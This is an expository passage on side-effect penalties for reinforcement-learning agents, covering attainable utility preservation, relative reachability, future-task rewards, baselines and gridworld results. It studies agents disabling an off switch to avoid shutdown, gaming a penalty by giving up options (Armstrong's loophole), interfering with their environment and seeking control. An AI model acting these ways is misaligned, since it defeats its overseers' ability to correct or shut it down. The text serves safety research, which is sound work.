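Suppose the agent could earn 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals after a no-op. Breaking a vase lowers the second figure to 3. The penalty is 3 and the scale is 20, so the agent loses 0.15β. An action that raised the second figure to 9 would reduce its reward by the same amount.

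Multiplying every auxiliary reward by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, but adding a constant doesn't. In an endless task, adding b to every auxiliary reward raises every Qᵢ by b/(1 − γ). The increase cancels in the penalty but raises the scale that the penalty is divided by. At γ = 0.996, the value used in the paper's experiments, rewards between 0 and 1 give Q-values of at most 250. Adding 1 to every reward adds 250 to each Q-value, which cuts the scaled penalty by at least half. In the paper, the designer can also divide by the penalty for some mild action. Constants then have no effect, because that penalty also depends only on differences between Q-values.

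The scale also varies between states. The penalty for losing 3 is 0.15β when the agent's total ability is 20, but 0.5β when it is 6. An agent that expects many penalties could benefit from increasing its abilities first. Doubling the total from 20 to 40 incurs a one-time penalty of β, but halves the penalty for any later loss of a given size.

The auxiliary Q-values are optimal values for fixed reward functions, so they don't depend on the policy the agent follows. The scaled penalty is therefore a fixed function of s and a. It can replace the charge c(s, a) in the penalised Bellman equation, and the earlier results about the optimal value as a function of β still apply.

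### Learning the penalty and the policy together

An agent that has to learn by trial and error doesn't know the auxiliary Q-values in advance. Turner and colleagues have it learn them alongside its own policy. After moving from s to s′ by action a, the agent updates its table for each auxiliary goal:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α { Rᵢ(s, a) + γ max over a′ of Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) }

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves towards its new target. The agent then updates one more table in the same way, using r_AUP as the reward, and chooses its actions from that table. With 30 auxiliary goals, it therefore updates 31 tables on each move. The agent never has to pursue an auxiliary goal to learn about it, because Q-learning can estimate the value of the best policy while the agent follows another.

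r_AUP changes during training because the agent computes it from estimates that are still improving. Turner and colleagues outline a proof that all the tables still converge with probability 1. They assume a finite MDP with γ below 1 and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state, though less and less often. The learning rates must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

The auxiliary rewards never change, so the auxiliary tables converge by the standard Q-learning theorem. The penalty has n terms, each containing two Q-values, so once every Qᵢ is within ε/(2n) of its limit, the penalty is within ε of its own limit.

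The scaled penalty converges too, as long as the scale stays away from zero. Let C be the smallest limiting value of SCALE, and B the largest limiting value of SCALE + PENALTY. If both estimates are within δ of their limits, with δ below C, the error in r_AUP is at most

β B δ / { C (C − δ) }

This shrinks to zero with δ.

Finally, once r_AUP is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of its limit, the optimal values under the current and final rewards differ by at most ε/2. Q-learning brings the agent's estimates within ε/2 of the current optimal values, and so within ε of the final ones. The outline treats the reward as fixed in this last step. The reward is still drifting slightly, but the drift shrinks to zero, so the conclusion should hold.

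Turner and colleagues set α = 1 in their experiments, which doesn't satisfy the condition on learning rates. This is harmless in a deterministic world, because each update replaces one entry with the right-hand side of its Bellman equation.

### Why finishing the task costs β

In four of the paper's five test worlds, the agent receives a task reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, where the episode ends. After that it can't earn anything on any auxiliary goal, so Qᵢ is zero for the final move. The penalty for that move is

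Σᵢ | 0 − Qᵢ(s, no-op) | = SCALE(s)

The ratio is 1 whatever the auxiliary goals are, so the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − β. When β is above 1, reaching the goal lowers the agent's total reward. Doing nothing carries no penalty, so the agent never ends the episode at the goal.

This narrows the useful range of weights. In the earlier two-route example, suppose the charges of 0.1 for opening the door and 0.2 for breaking the vase are scaled AUP charges, and add the charge for finishing. The values become

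- short route: 0.729(1 − β) − 0.28β = 0.729 − 1.009β
- long route: 0.590(1 − β) − 0.1β = 0.590 − 0.690β
- staying put: 0

The agent now takes the long route when β is between about 0.43 and 0.86, instead of between 0.77 and 5.90. It switches from the short route to the long one at a lower β because the long route also delays the penalty for finishing.

The penalty for finishing the task results from how an MDP represents the end of an episode. A real robot that has delivered a box can still do other things, but in the model it can receive no more reward, just like a robot that has been destroyed. A designer could avoid the penalty by letting the episode continue after the goal. But the penalty is useful when it applies to an agent switching itself off, since Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it.

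### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- Options is the Box environment under another name. The agent should not push the crate into the corner.
- In Damage, a human paces back and forth near the agent's route, and the agent should not bump into them.
- In Correction, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch. The agent should leave the switch alone, which means it can't reach the goal.
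- Offset is a version of the Vase environment. The agent should not put the rescued vase back on the belt.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a human, and the agent should not stop it.

Completing the task earned a reward of 1. Causing the side effect subtracted 2 from a performance score that the agent couldn't see. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps.

Each trial used new, randomly drawn auxiliary goals. Each goal assigned every state a reward between 0 and 1 and contained no information about crates, people or switches. By default there were 30 goals, with β = 0.67. The agents learned by exploring randomly for 4,000 episodes, then taking random actions a fifth of the time for another 2,000. The learning curves average 50 trials.

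With just five random goals, this version, called model-free because the agent has no model of its environment, avoided the side effect and completed the task in every world except Correction. Turner and colleagues argue that if abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't have side effects".

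A rough calculation suggests why so few are enough in Options. Suppose the agent and the crate can each be in about ten places, giving 100 states, and that wedging the crate in the corner leaves only the ten states that differ in the agent's own position. With γ near 1, the agent's ability to achieve a random goal depends almost entirely on the best state it can reach and stay in. Before the crate is wedged, that state is equally likely to be any of the 100, so wedging the crate puts it out of reach with probability 90%. The best of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 0.990 and the best of ten averages 0.909, so the agent's abilities fall by about 8%. At β = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.055.

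The safe route is two moves longer. Discounting the remaining goal reward of 0.33 for two more steps lowers it by 0.0026. Each extra move also brings the agent one step nearer to or further from its best state, which changes its ability by up to about 1 − γ, or 0.4%. The detour therefore reduces the agent's total return by at most about 0.008, much less than the penalty for wedging the crate. The same reasoning explains Turner and colleagues' finding that a low γ discourages the agent from moving at all. At γ = 0.9, a single step can change its ability by about 10%. Performance in Options was best at γ ≈ 0.996 and got worse closer to 1, because the auxiliary values became harder to learn.

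Random rewards for individual states are less promising in large worlds. If an action made half of a million states unreachable, the best remaining random reward would be only about a millionth lower on average. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, an online account of the experiments, reports that Options had significantly more states than the other gridworlds and that performance suffered most there when there were few auxiliary goals. For the much larger worlds of the SafeLife benchmark, the researchers switched to a random reward computed from a learned summary of the scene.

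The paper then compares variants that each change one design choice. Except for the model-free agent and the one with no penalty, these agents plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment and use inaction rollouts.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP (stepwise inaction, all changes, rollouts) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
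| Model-free AUP (no rollouts) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction, losses only) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passes Offset and Interference because these worlds test for bad behaviour that a penalty can cause. Every penalty passes Options and Damage, so the penalties' results differ only in the other three worlds. The baselines cause the failures in Offset and Interference, as in the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues.

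The table is weak evidence that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability, because the relative reachability agent also had a different baseline and ignored gains. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their design choices. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, states that it would, inferring this from how the variants performed. The remaining advantage of attainable utility is that it takes less computation.

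### The off switch and the case for penalising gains

Turner and colleagues justify penalising an agent for becoming more capable by arguing that the designer must be able to correct the agent, and the agent must be able to carry out the correction. Suppose a factory robot predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. It can't earn its task reward while it is off, so it has a reason to hide. Hiding leaves the robot better able to achieve almost every goal than shutdown would, so a penalty that counts only losses is zero. If the penalty also counts gains, it is large.

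*Attainable Utility Preservation* describes the penalty for losses as keeping the agent able to do the right thing, and the penalty for gains as keeping people able to make it do so. The second protection is limited because an agent that accepts shutdown might still manipulate people if it could do so without gaining power.

The model-free agent's penalty counts gains, but the agent still disables the switch in Correction because it looks only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues explain this with a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. If the agent disables the switch on the first step, the agent stays on forever and can get a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, as an agent pursuing this goal would.

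The paper gives the difference between these two values as 1, but by its own definitions the difference is zero, since the agent is on at every step in both cases. Either way, the penalty is tiny compared with the difference of 250 between staying on and being shut down. A large penalty applies on the second step, when another no-op would lead to shutdown, but the agent can avoid it by disabling the switch on the first step.

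Rollouts correct this by comparing what the agent could achieve after disabling the switch and then waiting with what it could achieve after only waiting. An agent that only waits is shut down, so disabling the switch incurs the full penalty. The variant with the starting-state baseline fails even with rollouts, because the agent can still disable the switch in the starting state. Its abilities there are already high, and disabling the switch keeps them high. The model-free and starting-state agents left the switch alone only when β was above 1, and at those values they had no reason to reach the goal.

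Krakovna and colleagues ran the same environment with their own penalties. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, and left it alone when these measures counted all changes. The two papers' results agree on this point. The unreachability penalty also kept agents from disabling the switch, because an agent that stays on can't return to a baseline state in which the episode is over. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for stepwise inaction, because their method of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment and this one is not deterministic.

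The papers disagree about the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, every penalty with this baseline kept the agent from disabling the switch, probably because doing so is irreversible. The choice of weight may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used β = 0.67, while Krakovna and colleagues tried weights up to 300 and kept the best-scoring one. In this environment, an agent that does nothing gets the best possible score, so any penalty that grows when the agent disables the switch can prevent it from doing so if the weight is large enough. If the penalty uses the inaction baseline and counts only losses, disabling the switch incurs no penalty, so no weight helps.

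The result also depends on how the environment represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that it doesn't hold in another gridworld, Safe Interruptibility, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

### When change would be welcome

Correction does not identify the switch as a person's command. If the episode ended after two steps because a faulty door was about to trap the robot, the designer would probably want the robot to stop the door, and the AUP penalty would discourage this just as strongly. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a penalty on all changes can hinder desirable changes more than a penalty on losses alone.

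Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to the rate of production, and its impact penalty depends on how much more waste, by mass, it releases than a plant that isn't running. It can choose between several reactions with different waste products, some toxic and some harmless, such as oxygen. The penalty doesn't distinguish between toxic and harmless waste, so the system chooses a reaction that produces little waste, even if that waste is toxic.

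Suppose two reactions each earn 10 per hour, one releasing 1 kg of toxic waste and the other 5 kg of oxygen. Their penalised rewards are 10 − β and 10 − 5β. The toxic reaction is better at every positive β up to 10, and above that the plant shuts down, so no positive β makes the oxygen reaction optimal. Lindner and colleagues add that if the system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, it should do so, but the penalty would discourage it.

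One response is to count only harmful changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only actions with negative effects. For AUP, counting only losses would remove the penalty for improving the agent's abilities, but also the protection against disabling the off switch. The designer then has to decide which error would be worse in the agent's setting.

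Another response is to choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using the Q-functions it learns as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The agent would then be penalized for disturbing vases, making messes or interfering with equipment, without a separate rule for each. Lindner and colleagues accept that well-chosen value functions could distinguish good effects from bad ones. But choosing functions that are right for every possible state poses much the same difficulty as writing the full reward function, and they regard this as an open problem.

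Even well-chosen goals measure the agent's abilities, while the harm usually falls on people. Daniel Filan, interviewing Turner on AXRP, observed that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer display it, and asked why the penalty should measure the robot's abilities instead. Turner answered that it is hard to specify which actions a human has available, let alone measure what they could achieve. If people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, that limits how much they can lose. Turner acknowledged that a robot's ability doesn't always correspond to a person's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that the options AUP protects are the agent's own.

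The gap matters most when the effects are far from the agent. A robot that breaks a nearby machine loses options itself, but pollution downstream of a plant may not change what the plant's control system can do. *Attainable Utility Preservation* originally expressed optimism that the method would basically solve side effects for AI below human level. A note added in June 2021 limits that optimism to solving a significant part of the problem for a single agent serving a single person, and states that difficulties are likely when the agent has no body or its effects are distant from it.

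By then, Turner was also less hopeful about using impact penalties on very capable AI. On AXRP he compared the permitted impact to a knob. Even if the knob worked, he said, an agent held to a low setting would accomplish less, so competing firms would each be tempted to turn it up a little further. With many firms deciding independently, he expected someone to turn it too far.

### Lowering the penalty by giving up options

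In 2020, Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection. He argued that impact penalties like AUP can make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it has a reason to prevent its future self from making certain choices. An agent that maximises reward in a fixed world normally has no such reason, because extra options can't make it worse off. But an impact penalty depends on what the agent could achieve, so the agent may be able to reduce the penalty by making itself less able to do things it never intended to do.

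Suppose a robot has to walk to a certain square and stay there. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1, once, for reaching a lamp. With γ = 0.9, the robot's ability to achieve this goal is 0.9ᵏ when it is k steps from the lamp. Its path starts ten steps from the lamp, passes within two steps of it and ends ten steps away again. Let the penalty at each step be the absolute change in this ability, without scaling. The robot is penalized at every step, because moving towards the lamp raises the ability and moving away lowers it. The discounted total is about 0.46.

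Suppose the robot can commit, without using a time step, to never entering the lamp's square. Its ability to reach the lamp falls from 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 to zero, which incurs a single penalty of 0.35. Walking past the lamp then has no effect on this ability, so it adds no further penalty. By giving up an option it was never going to use, the robot reduces its total penalty by about 0.11. Its behaviour in the world is unchanged, so the lower penalty doesn't reflect any reduction in side effects.

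The robot can avoid the penalty in a similar way under the other baselines. If the comparison is with a robot that never left its starting place, the baseline ability is always 0.35. A robot that comes within two steps of the lamp is then penalized because its ability exceeds the baseline. It could avoid this by committing itself to wait before any trip to the lamp, for long enough to keep its ability at 0.35.

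Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the problem to the deviation measure. Attainable utility is a maximum over all policies the agent might follow, so it changes if the set of available actions changes. A penalty that depends only on states, such as one that counts broken vases, doesn't have this problem under any of the baselines. Relative reachability does, since it also uses the agent's best policy for reaching each state.

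One reply is that the AUP reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. An agent that maximises such a reward is time-consistent, because the Bellman equation assumes that it will choose optimally later. The inconsistency appears only because the robot's commitment lies outside the model. The commitment changes the set of actions, and therefore the auxiliary Q-values, so the robot has a different reward function afterwards. If the designer models the commitment as an action that sets a state variable "locked", there is again a single reward function, and the robot's earlier and later selves agree about what to do.

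This reply removes the inconsistency but not the loophole. In the enlarged model, the robot still loses 0.35 if it locks itself out and 0.46 if it walks past the lamp unlocked, so it locks itself out. Armstrong also makes this point. Removing an action is almost the same as moving to a state where that action does nothing, so an agent can be formally time-consistent and still reduce its own options.

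A commenter on Armstrong's post argues that a free action missing from the model is a separate kind of misspecification. The commenter also points out that the trick depends on how the penalty is computed. If something outside the agent calculates the auxiliary values as though the agent were unrestricted, a commitment doesn't lower the penalty. That would work for a promise, but a robot that has removed its own arm can do less, and a calculation that ignores this no longer measures what the robot can achieve. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* also examines ways for an agent to get around impact penalties by acting through other agents.

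## Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation each start from a formula for impact. Krakovna and colleagues started their 2020 paper on future tasks by asking why side effects matter. They answered that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. A broken vase matters because someone may ask the agent to put flowers in it. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, breaking the vase wouldn't matter. The designer doesn't know what the later task will be, but can reward the agent for staying able to do many possible ones.

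The resulting measure is close to relative reachability. On AXRP, Krakovna called the original formula "a bit ad hoc" and said it was reassuring to arrive at something so similar from a different starting point.

### The reward and the factor D

The model has two tasks, the current one and one unknown future task. The environment doesn't reset between them, so the future task begins in whatever state the agent has left. Future task i is to reach a goal state gᵢ. It gives a reward of 1 on arrival and then ends. F(i) is the probability of task i, and Krakovna and colleagues make every state an equally likely goal. If the best policy for reaching gᵢ takes Nᵢ(s) steps from state s, the optimal value of the task is

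Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

This is the reachability of gᵢ from s, with the agent's own discount factor in place of γᵣ. Let U(s) be the average over all tasks:

U(s) = Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

The auxiliary reward in state s is then

r_aux(s) = β D(s) U(s)

where D(s) is 1 if s is terminal and 1 − γ otherwise.

The factor D comes from reading the discount factor as a probability. Suppose that in every non-terminal state the current task ends with probability 1 − γ, and the future task begins there. The chance that this happens at time t is γᵗ(1 − γ), because the current task must first survive t steps. If the agent reaches a terminal state at time T, which happens with probability γᵀ, the future task begins there with certainty. The expected value of the future task is therefore

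(1 − γ) { U(s₀) + γ U(s₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹ U(sₜ₌ᵀ₋₁) } + γᵀ U(sₜ₌ᵀ)

This is the discounted sum of D(s)U(s) along the path. The weights add to (1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ = 1, so the sum is a weighted average of U, and the total auxiliary reward lies between 0 and β. In a four-step episode with γ = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.073 for the four states before the final one, and 0.656 for the final state.

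Stopping in a state and staying there forever now earn the same. If s is terminal, the agent receives βU(s) once. If s is not terminal and the agent never leaves, it receives

(1 − γ) β U(s) (1 + γ + γ² + …) = β U(s)

Without the factor 1 − γ, staying in state s forever would earn βU(s)/(1 − γ), which is ten times as much when γ = 0.9. The agent might then have a reason never to finish its task.

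As γ approaches 1, the auxiliary reward the agent receives before the terminal state shrinks to zero. *Be Considerate* (2021) shows that at γ = 1 the agent receives the auxiliary reward only in the terminal state. The paper also replaces the agent's own future tasks with those of other agents who may use the environment afterwards. When γ = 1, the reward of Krakovna and colleagues is a special case of the paper's reward.

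Rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state is also a special case, with a single future task whose goal is s₀. When every state is a possible goal, returning to s₀ is one task among many. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette cannot return to s₀ whatever else it does, but it can still lose more reward by setting the kitchen on fire, which makes other future tasks impossible.

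Krakovna and colleagues expect very simple tasks, each of which consists of reaching one state, to be enough, because more complicated tasks often break down into such parts. For example, if the agent avoids breaking either of two vases, it also stays able to do a task that needs both.

### A definition of interference

Without a baseline, this reward leads the agent to interfere in the Sushi environment, because taking the sushi away raises U. Krakovna also warned in the AXRP interview that such an agent might try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and prevent people from eliminating options.

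Earlier work had described interference only through examples like this one. Krakovna and colleagues define it by removing the task. Let π′ be a baseline policy that represents the default course of action, such as always taking the no-op. The no-reward MDP has the same states, actions and transitions as the original, but the task reward is zero everywhere. The value of a policy π in it comes from the auxiliary reward alone:

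W_π(s₀) = E[r_aux(s₀) + γ r_aux(s₁) + γ² r_aux(s₂) + …]

An agent with no task should gain nothing by departing from the default policy π′. The auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if some policy π violates this requirement, with W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀).

The simplest example has two states, x₀ and x₁. The agent starts in x₀, where action a leads to x₁ and action b leaves it in x₀. It can never leave x₁. The baseline policy always takes a. State x₀ can represent the sushi being on the belt, and x₁ the human having eaten it.

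There are two future tasks. Task 0 is to be in x₀, and task 1 is to be in x₁. From x₀ their values are 1 and γ, since x₁ is one step away. From x₁ they are 0 and 1. Hence

- U(x₀) = F(0) + γ F(1)
- U(x₁) = F(1)

Both policies receive the same reward at time 0, when the agent is in x₀. After that, the total for always taking a is γβF(1), and the total for always taking b is γβ{F(0) + γF(1)}. Staying in x₀ is better exactly when

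F(0) > (1 − γ) F(1)

A policy that stays for a while and then leaves earns between these two totals, so it doesn't change the condition. By staying, the agent keeps task 0 available and delays task 1 by one step. At γ = 0.9, the agent therefore interferes unless task 1 is at least ten times as likely as task 0. At γ = 0.99, task 1 would have to be at least a hundred times as likely. The weight β cancels, so a smaller β doesn't remove the incentive, although a task reward could outweigh it.

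The definition is a minimum requirement. An auxiliary reward of zero satisfies it but does nothing to prevent side effects. Daniel Filan objected on AXRP that the definition determines only which policy should be best when there is no task, not how to rank the others. That ranking matters once the agent has a task, because the agent must then depart from the baseline and can do so in better or worse ways. Krakovna agreed and called the definition the best she could come up with, but "not the final answer".

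### Adding a reference agent

Krakovna and colleagues remove the interference incentive by rewarding the agent only for future tasks that would have been possible by default. When the agent reaches state sₜ, they run the baseline policy from s₀ for t steps to get the baseline state bₜ. They imagine two agents attempting future task i at the same time, one starting from sₜ and a reference agent starting from bₜ. If one of them reaches gᵢ first, it waits there. The agent receives the reward of 1 only when both have arrived.

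The value of the task now depends on a pair of states. It is 1 when both agents are at the goal, and otherwise it satisfies

Vᵢ(s, b) = γ max over a of E[Vᵢ(s′, b′)]

Here s′ follows from the agent's action a, and b′ follows from the action that the best policy for task i takes in b. The reference agent did nothing during the current task, but it acts optimally in the imagined future task.

Krakovna and colleagues give the solution as

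Vᵢ(s, b) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))]

In a deterministic environment this is easy to check. Suppose the agent is three steps from the goal and the reference agent is five steps away. The later arrival takes five steps, so the value is γ⁵. After one step the distances are two and four, the value is γ⁴, and multiplying by γ gives γ⁵ again. If one agent has already arrived, its distance stays at zero while the other's falls, and the same argument applies. The larger distance gives the smaller value, so the formula reduces to

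Vᵢ(s, b) = min{ Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(b) }

An agent that does better than the reference agent therefore gains nothing from it. This is enough to show that the baseline policy is optimal when there is no task. For any state sₜ that the agent might be in,

min{ Vᵢ(sₜ), Vᵢ(bₜ) } ≤ Vᵢ(bₜ)

The right-hand side is what the agent would receive in bₜ, the state the baseline policy would have taken it to. The inequality holds for every task at every time step, so it also holds for the average over tasks and the discounted sum over time. Hence W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀) for every policy π.

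In the two-state example, the baseline state is x₁ from step 1 on. An agent that stays in x₀ now receives nothing for task 0, because the reference agent can't get back to x₀. For task 1 it receives γF(1) instead of F(1), because the reference agent has to wait for the agent. With equally likely tasks, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the total for staying falls from 0.95 to 0.50, while the total for leaving remains 0.545.

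The proof by Krakovna and colleagues also holds for more complex rewards if the designer defines the joint value as the minimum of the two separate values, because the inequality doesn't depend on what the future tasks are. *Be Considerate* uses this form with arbitrary value functions, comparing the agent's final state with its starting state. The proof still covers only episodes that neither policy ends, because it sets D to 1 − γ at every step.

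### The link to relative reachability

Relative reachability charges the agent for the average loss of reachability, truncated at zero. For a single goal in a deterministic environment, the loss is

max{ Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s), 0 } = Vᵢ(b) − min{ Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(b) }

Averaging over equally likely goals and rearranging gives

Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s, b) = U(b) − d(s; b)

where d is relative reachability with γᵣ = γ. The auxiliary reward is therefore

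r_aux(s, b) = β D(s) U(b) − β D(s) d(s; b)

It consists of a relative reachability penalty and a bonus that depends on the baseline state. If the baseline state never changes, the bonus has the same total in every episode, because the weights D(s) with discounting always add up to 1:

β U(b) { (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) + γᵀ } = β U(b)

This holds no matter when the agent stops, or if it never stops. The bonus then has no effect on the optimal policy, and only the penalty matters. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the two methods produce the same incentives in deterministic environments. The timing of the penalty still differs, since the usual relative reachability penalty applies the full βd at every step. An agent that has already done some damage can therefore reduce its total penalty by ending the episode sooner, whereas D removes this advantage.

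If the baseline state changes, the total bonus can depend on when the agent stops. Suppose the human eats the sushi on step 5, which lowers U(b) from 0.8 to 0.5, and the agent can end the episode on step 2 without losing any options. With γ = 0.9 and no task reward, stopping earns 0.8β. Following the baseline policy earns

β { (1 − 0.9⁵) × 0.8 + 0.9⁵ × 0.5 } ≈ 0.62β

The baseline policy isn't optimal here, so by the definition above the agent has an interference incentive, even though the environment is deterministic. The incentive is mild, since the agent only stops early and doesn't touch the sushi, but it shows why the proof needs its assumption about the end of the episode.

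The bonus would cause a worse problem with stepwise inaction, because the baseline state would then follow from the agent's previous state. The agent could raise U(b) by taking the sushi off the belt and keeping it. Running the baseline from the start of the episode prevents this, because the agent's actions can't affect bₜ.

Naiff and Goel rewrite the joint value in a way that shows which losses count most. If the reference agent needs n′ steps and the agent needs n, then

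γ^max(n, n′) = γ^n′ × γ^max(n − n′, 0)

The first factor gives more weight to goals close to the baseline state, and the second measures how much the agent has fallen behind. At γ = 0.9, a two-step delay lowers the value of a task by 0.171 if the reference agent is one step from the goal, but by only 0.023 if it is twenty steps away.

### What fails when the environment is random

In a random environment, the result of the baseline policy varies. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room where a human walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and it should not break the vase itself the rest of the time.

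Independent simulations of the two worlds don't achieve this. Consider a future task that needs a whole vase, and ignore the time it takes. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives with probability 0.9 in the agent's world and, independently, with probability 0.9 in the reference world, so the task is possible in both with probability 0.81. If the agent blocks the human, the vase always survives in the agent's world, which raises the probability to 0.9 and gives the agent a reason to interfere.

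If the same chance events happen in both worlds, doing nothing gives 0.9, because the vase survives in both or in neither. Blocking the human also gives 0.9, since the agent earns nothing for a vase that the reference agent lost. Breaking the vase gives 0. This comparison discourages damage without encouraging interference, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest refining the definition to make the baseline policy optimal for each fixed random seed, the number that determines all chance events in a simulation. They don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

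Recent work on learned simulators offers a possible route. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models to predict how an observed sequence of events would have gone if the agent had acted differently and the randomness had stayed the same. When pairs of sequences with the same randomness are available, the model can learn from them directly. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues train an ordinary predictive model, infer the random input that would have made it produce the observed outcome, and rerun it with that input and a different action.

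Kim and colleagues use these predictions to separate the effect of an action from luck during learning. Several causal models can fit the same transition probabilities. Suppose the human breaks the vase on 10% of days if the agent waits and on 10% of days if it waves. We can't tell from these probabilities whether they are the same days. The learning method works with any causal model that fits the probabilities, but an impact penalty depends on which model is chosen, because the model determines which broken vases count as the agent's doing.

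Randomness also affects the formula for the joint value. Suppose the agent can reach a goal in three steps for certain, or gamble on an action that reaches it in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never. At γ = 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.81 and the safe route 0.729, so the best policy for the task is to gamble. But if the reference agent needs three steps, arriving early has no value, so the gamble is worth 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656, while the safe route is still worth 0.729.

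The maximum in the two-agent Bellman equation selects the safe route, while the closed formula uses the distances under the gambling policy and gives 0.656. The published proof does not account for this difference because it assumes that the same action is best no matter how long the reference agent takes. In random environments, the formula gives the value of an agent that follows its usual policy for the task, which can be lower than the optimal value. The two values are equal in deterministic environments.

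### The open door

To illustrate the case for running the baseline from the start, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to go to the shops. It must open the front door to get out, and if it doesn't close the door behind it, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Closing the door takes one more step.

Suppose that reaching the shop gives a reward of 1 and that γ = 0.9. The agent arrives on step 2 if it leaves the door open (a discounted reward of 0.81) and on step 3 if it closes the door (0.729). Let v be the part of the future-task value that depends on the vase staying whole, and ignore other differences between the routes.

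If the baseline runs from the start, the reference agent is still at home behind a closed door, with the vase intact. An agent that leaves the door open loses v in its terminal state, which reduces its return by 0.81βv. Closing the door reduces task reward by 0.081, so the agent closes it whenever βv is above 0.1.

Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, the agent receives a penalty βp for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, as in the example of the parcel on the conveyor belt. If the measure counts only losses, the two plans are worth

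- leaving the door open: 0.81 − βp
- closing the door: 0.729 − βp

The agent leaves the door open if βp is below 0.81 and stays at home if it is above 0.81. It does not close the door at any weight, and counting gains as well would only make closing it less attractive.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version. An agent driving along a straight road accelerates, and the no-op then keeps the car moving at a constant speed. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Under stepwise inaction, the agent receives the whole penalty for hitting the pedestrian at the moment it accelerates, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake at the crossing.

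Closing the door and braking are both forms of offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish desirable from undesirable offsetting by asking whether the effect is part of the task's purpose. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shops, so the agent should close it afterwards. When the task is to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, the vase's safety is the purpose, so the agent should not put it back on the belt.

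To prevent the undesirable kind, they reward the agent in every state where the task remains done. The future-task formula determines how large this reward has to be. Suppose the agent has saved the vase, half of the future tasks need it broken, and breaking it takes one move. In the baseline state the vase is already broken, so the agent is one step behind on those tasks. At γ = 0.99, breaking the vase raises the average future-task value by at most 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. With β = 100, that increase is worth at most 0.5 in total, or 0.005 per step. So it is enough to give the agent slightly more than 0.005 for every step on which the vase is safe.

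Of Lindner and colleagues' three objections to this remedy, only the first is weaker here. They worry that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting could make new side effects worthwhile for the agent, but the reward needed in this example is small, though it grows with β and with the number of steps it takes to undo the task. Their objection about tasks without a distinct goal state still applies, because the calculation assumes that the designer can recognise a safe vase. Their objection about shutdown also applies. Even at 0.005 per step, the agent would lose 0.5 in total if it were switched off, so it would prevent shutdown if it could do so at a smaller loss.

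A baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start also becomes less relevant over time. Krakovna noted on the AXRP podcast that if an agent acts continuously, its world drifts further from one in which it never acted. The comparison also depends on how many steps have passed since an arbitrary starting point. Restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward would help, but according to Krakovna this requires a task reward that arrives rarely and contains no shaping terms. It also requires rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, to catch delayed effects that would otherwise become part of the new baseline.

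### Experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future task reward in five gridworlds. Sushi tests for interference, and the other four test for side effects:

- In Sushi, the fastest path to the goal leaves the sushi alone, and a longer path takes it off the belt.
- In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. This is not the conveyor-belt environment of the same name.
- In Box, the shortest path pushes the box into a corner.
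- In Soko-coin-2 and Soko-coin-3, the agent has to collect two or three coins, with as many boxes in the way. It can get to the coins faster by pushing the boxes into places from which it can't move them again.
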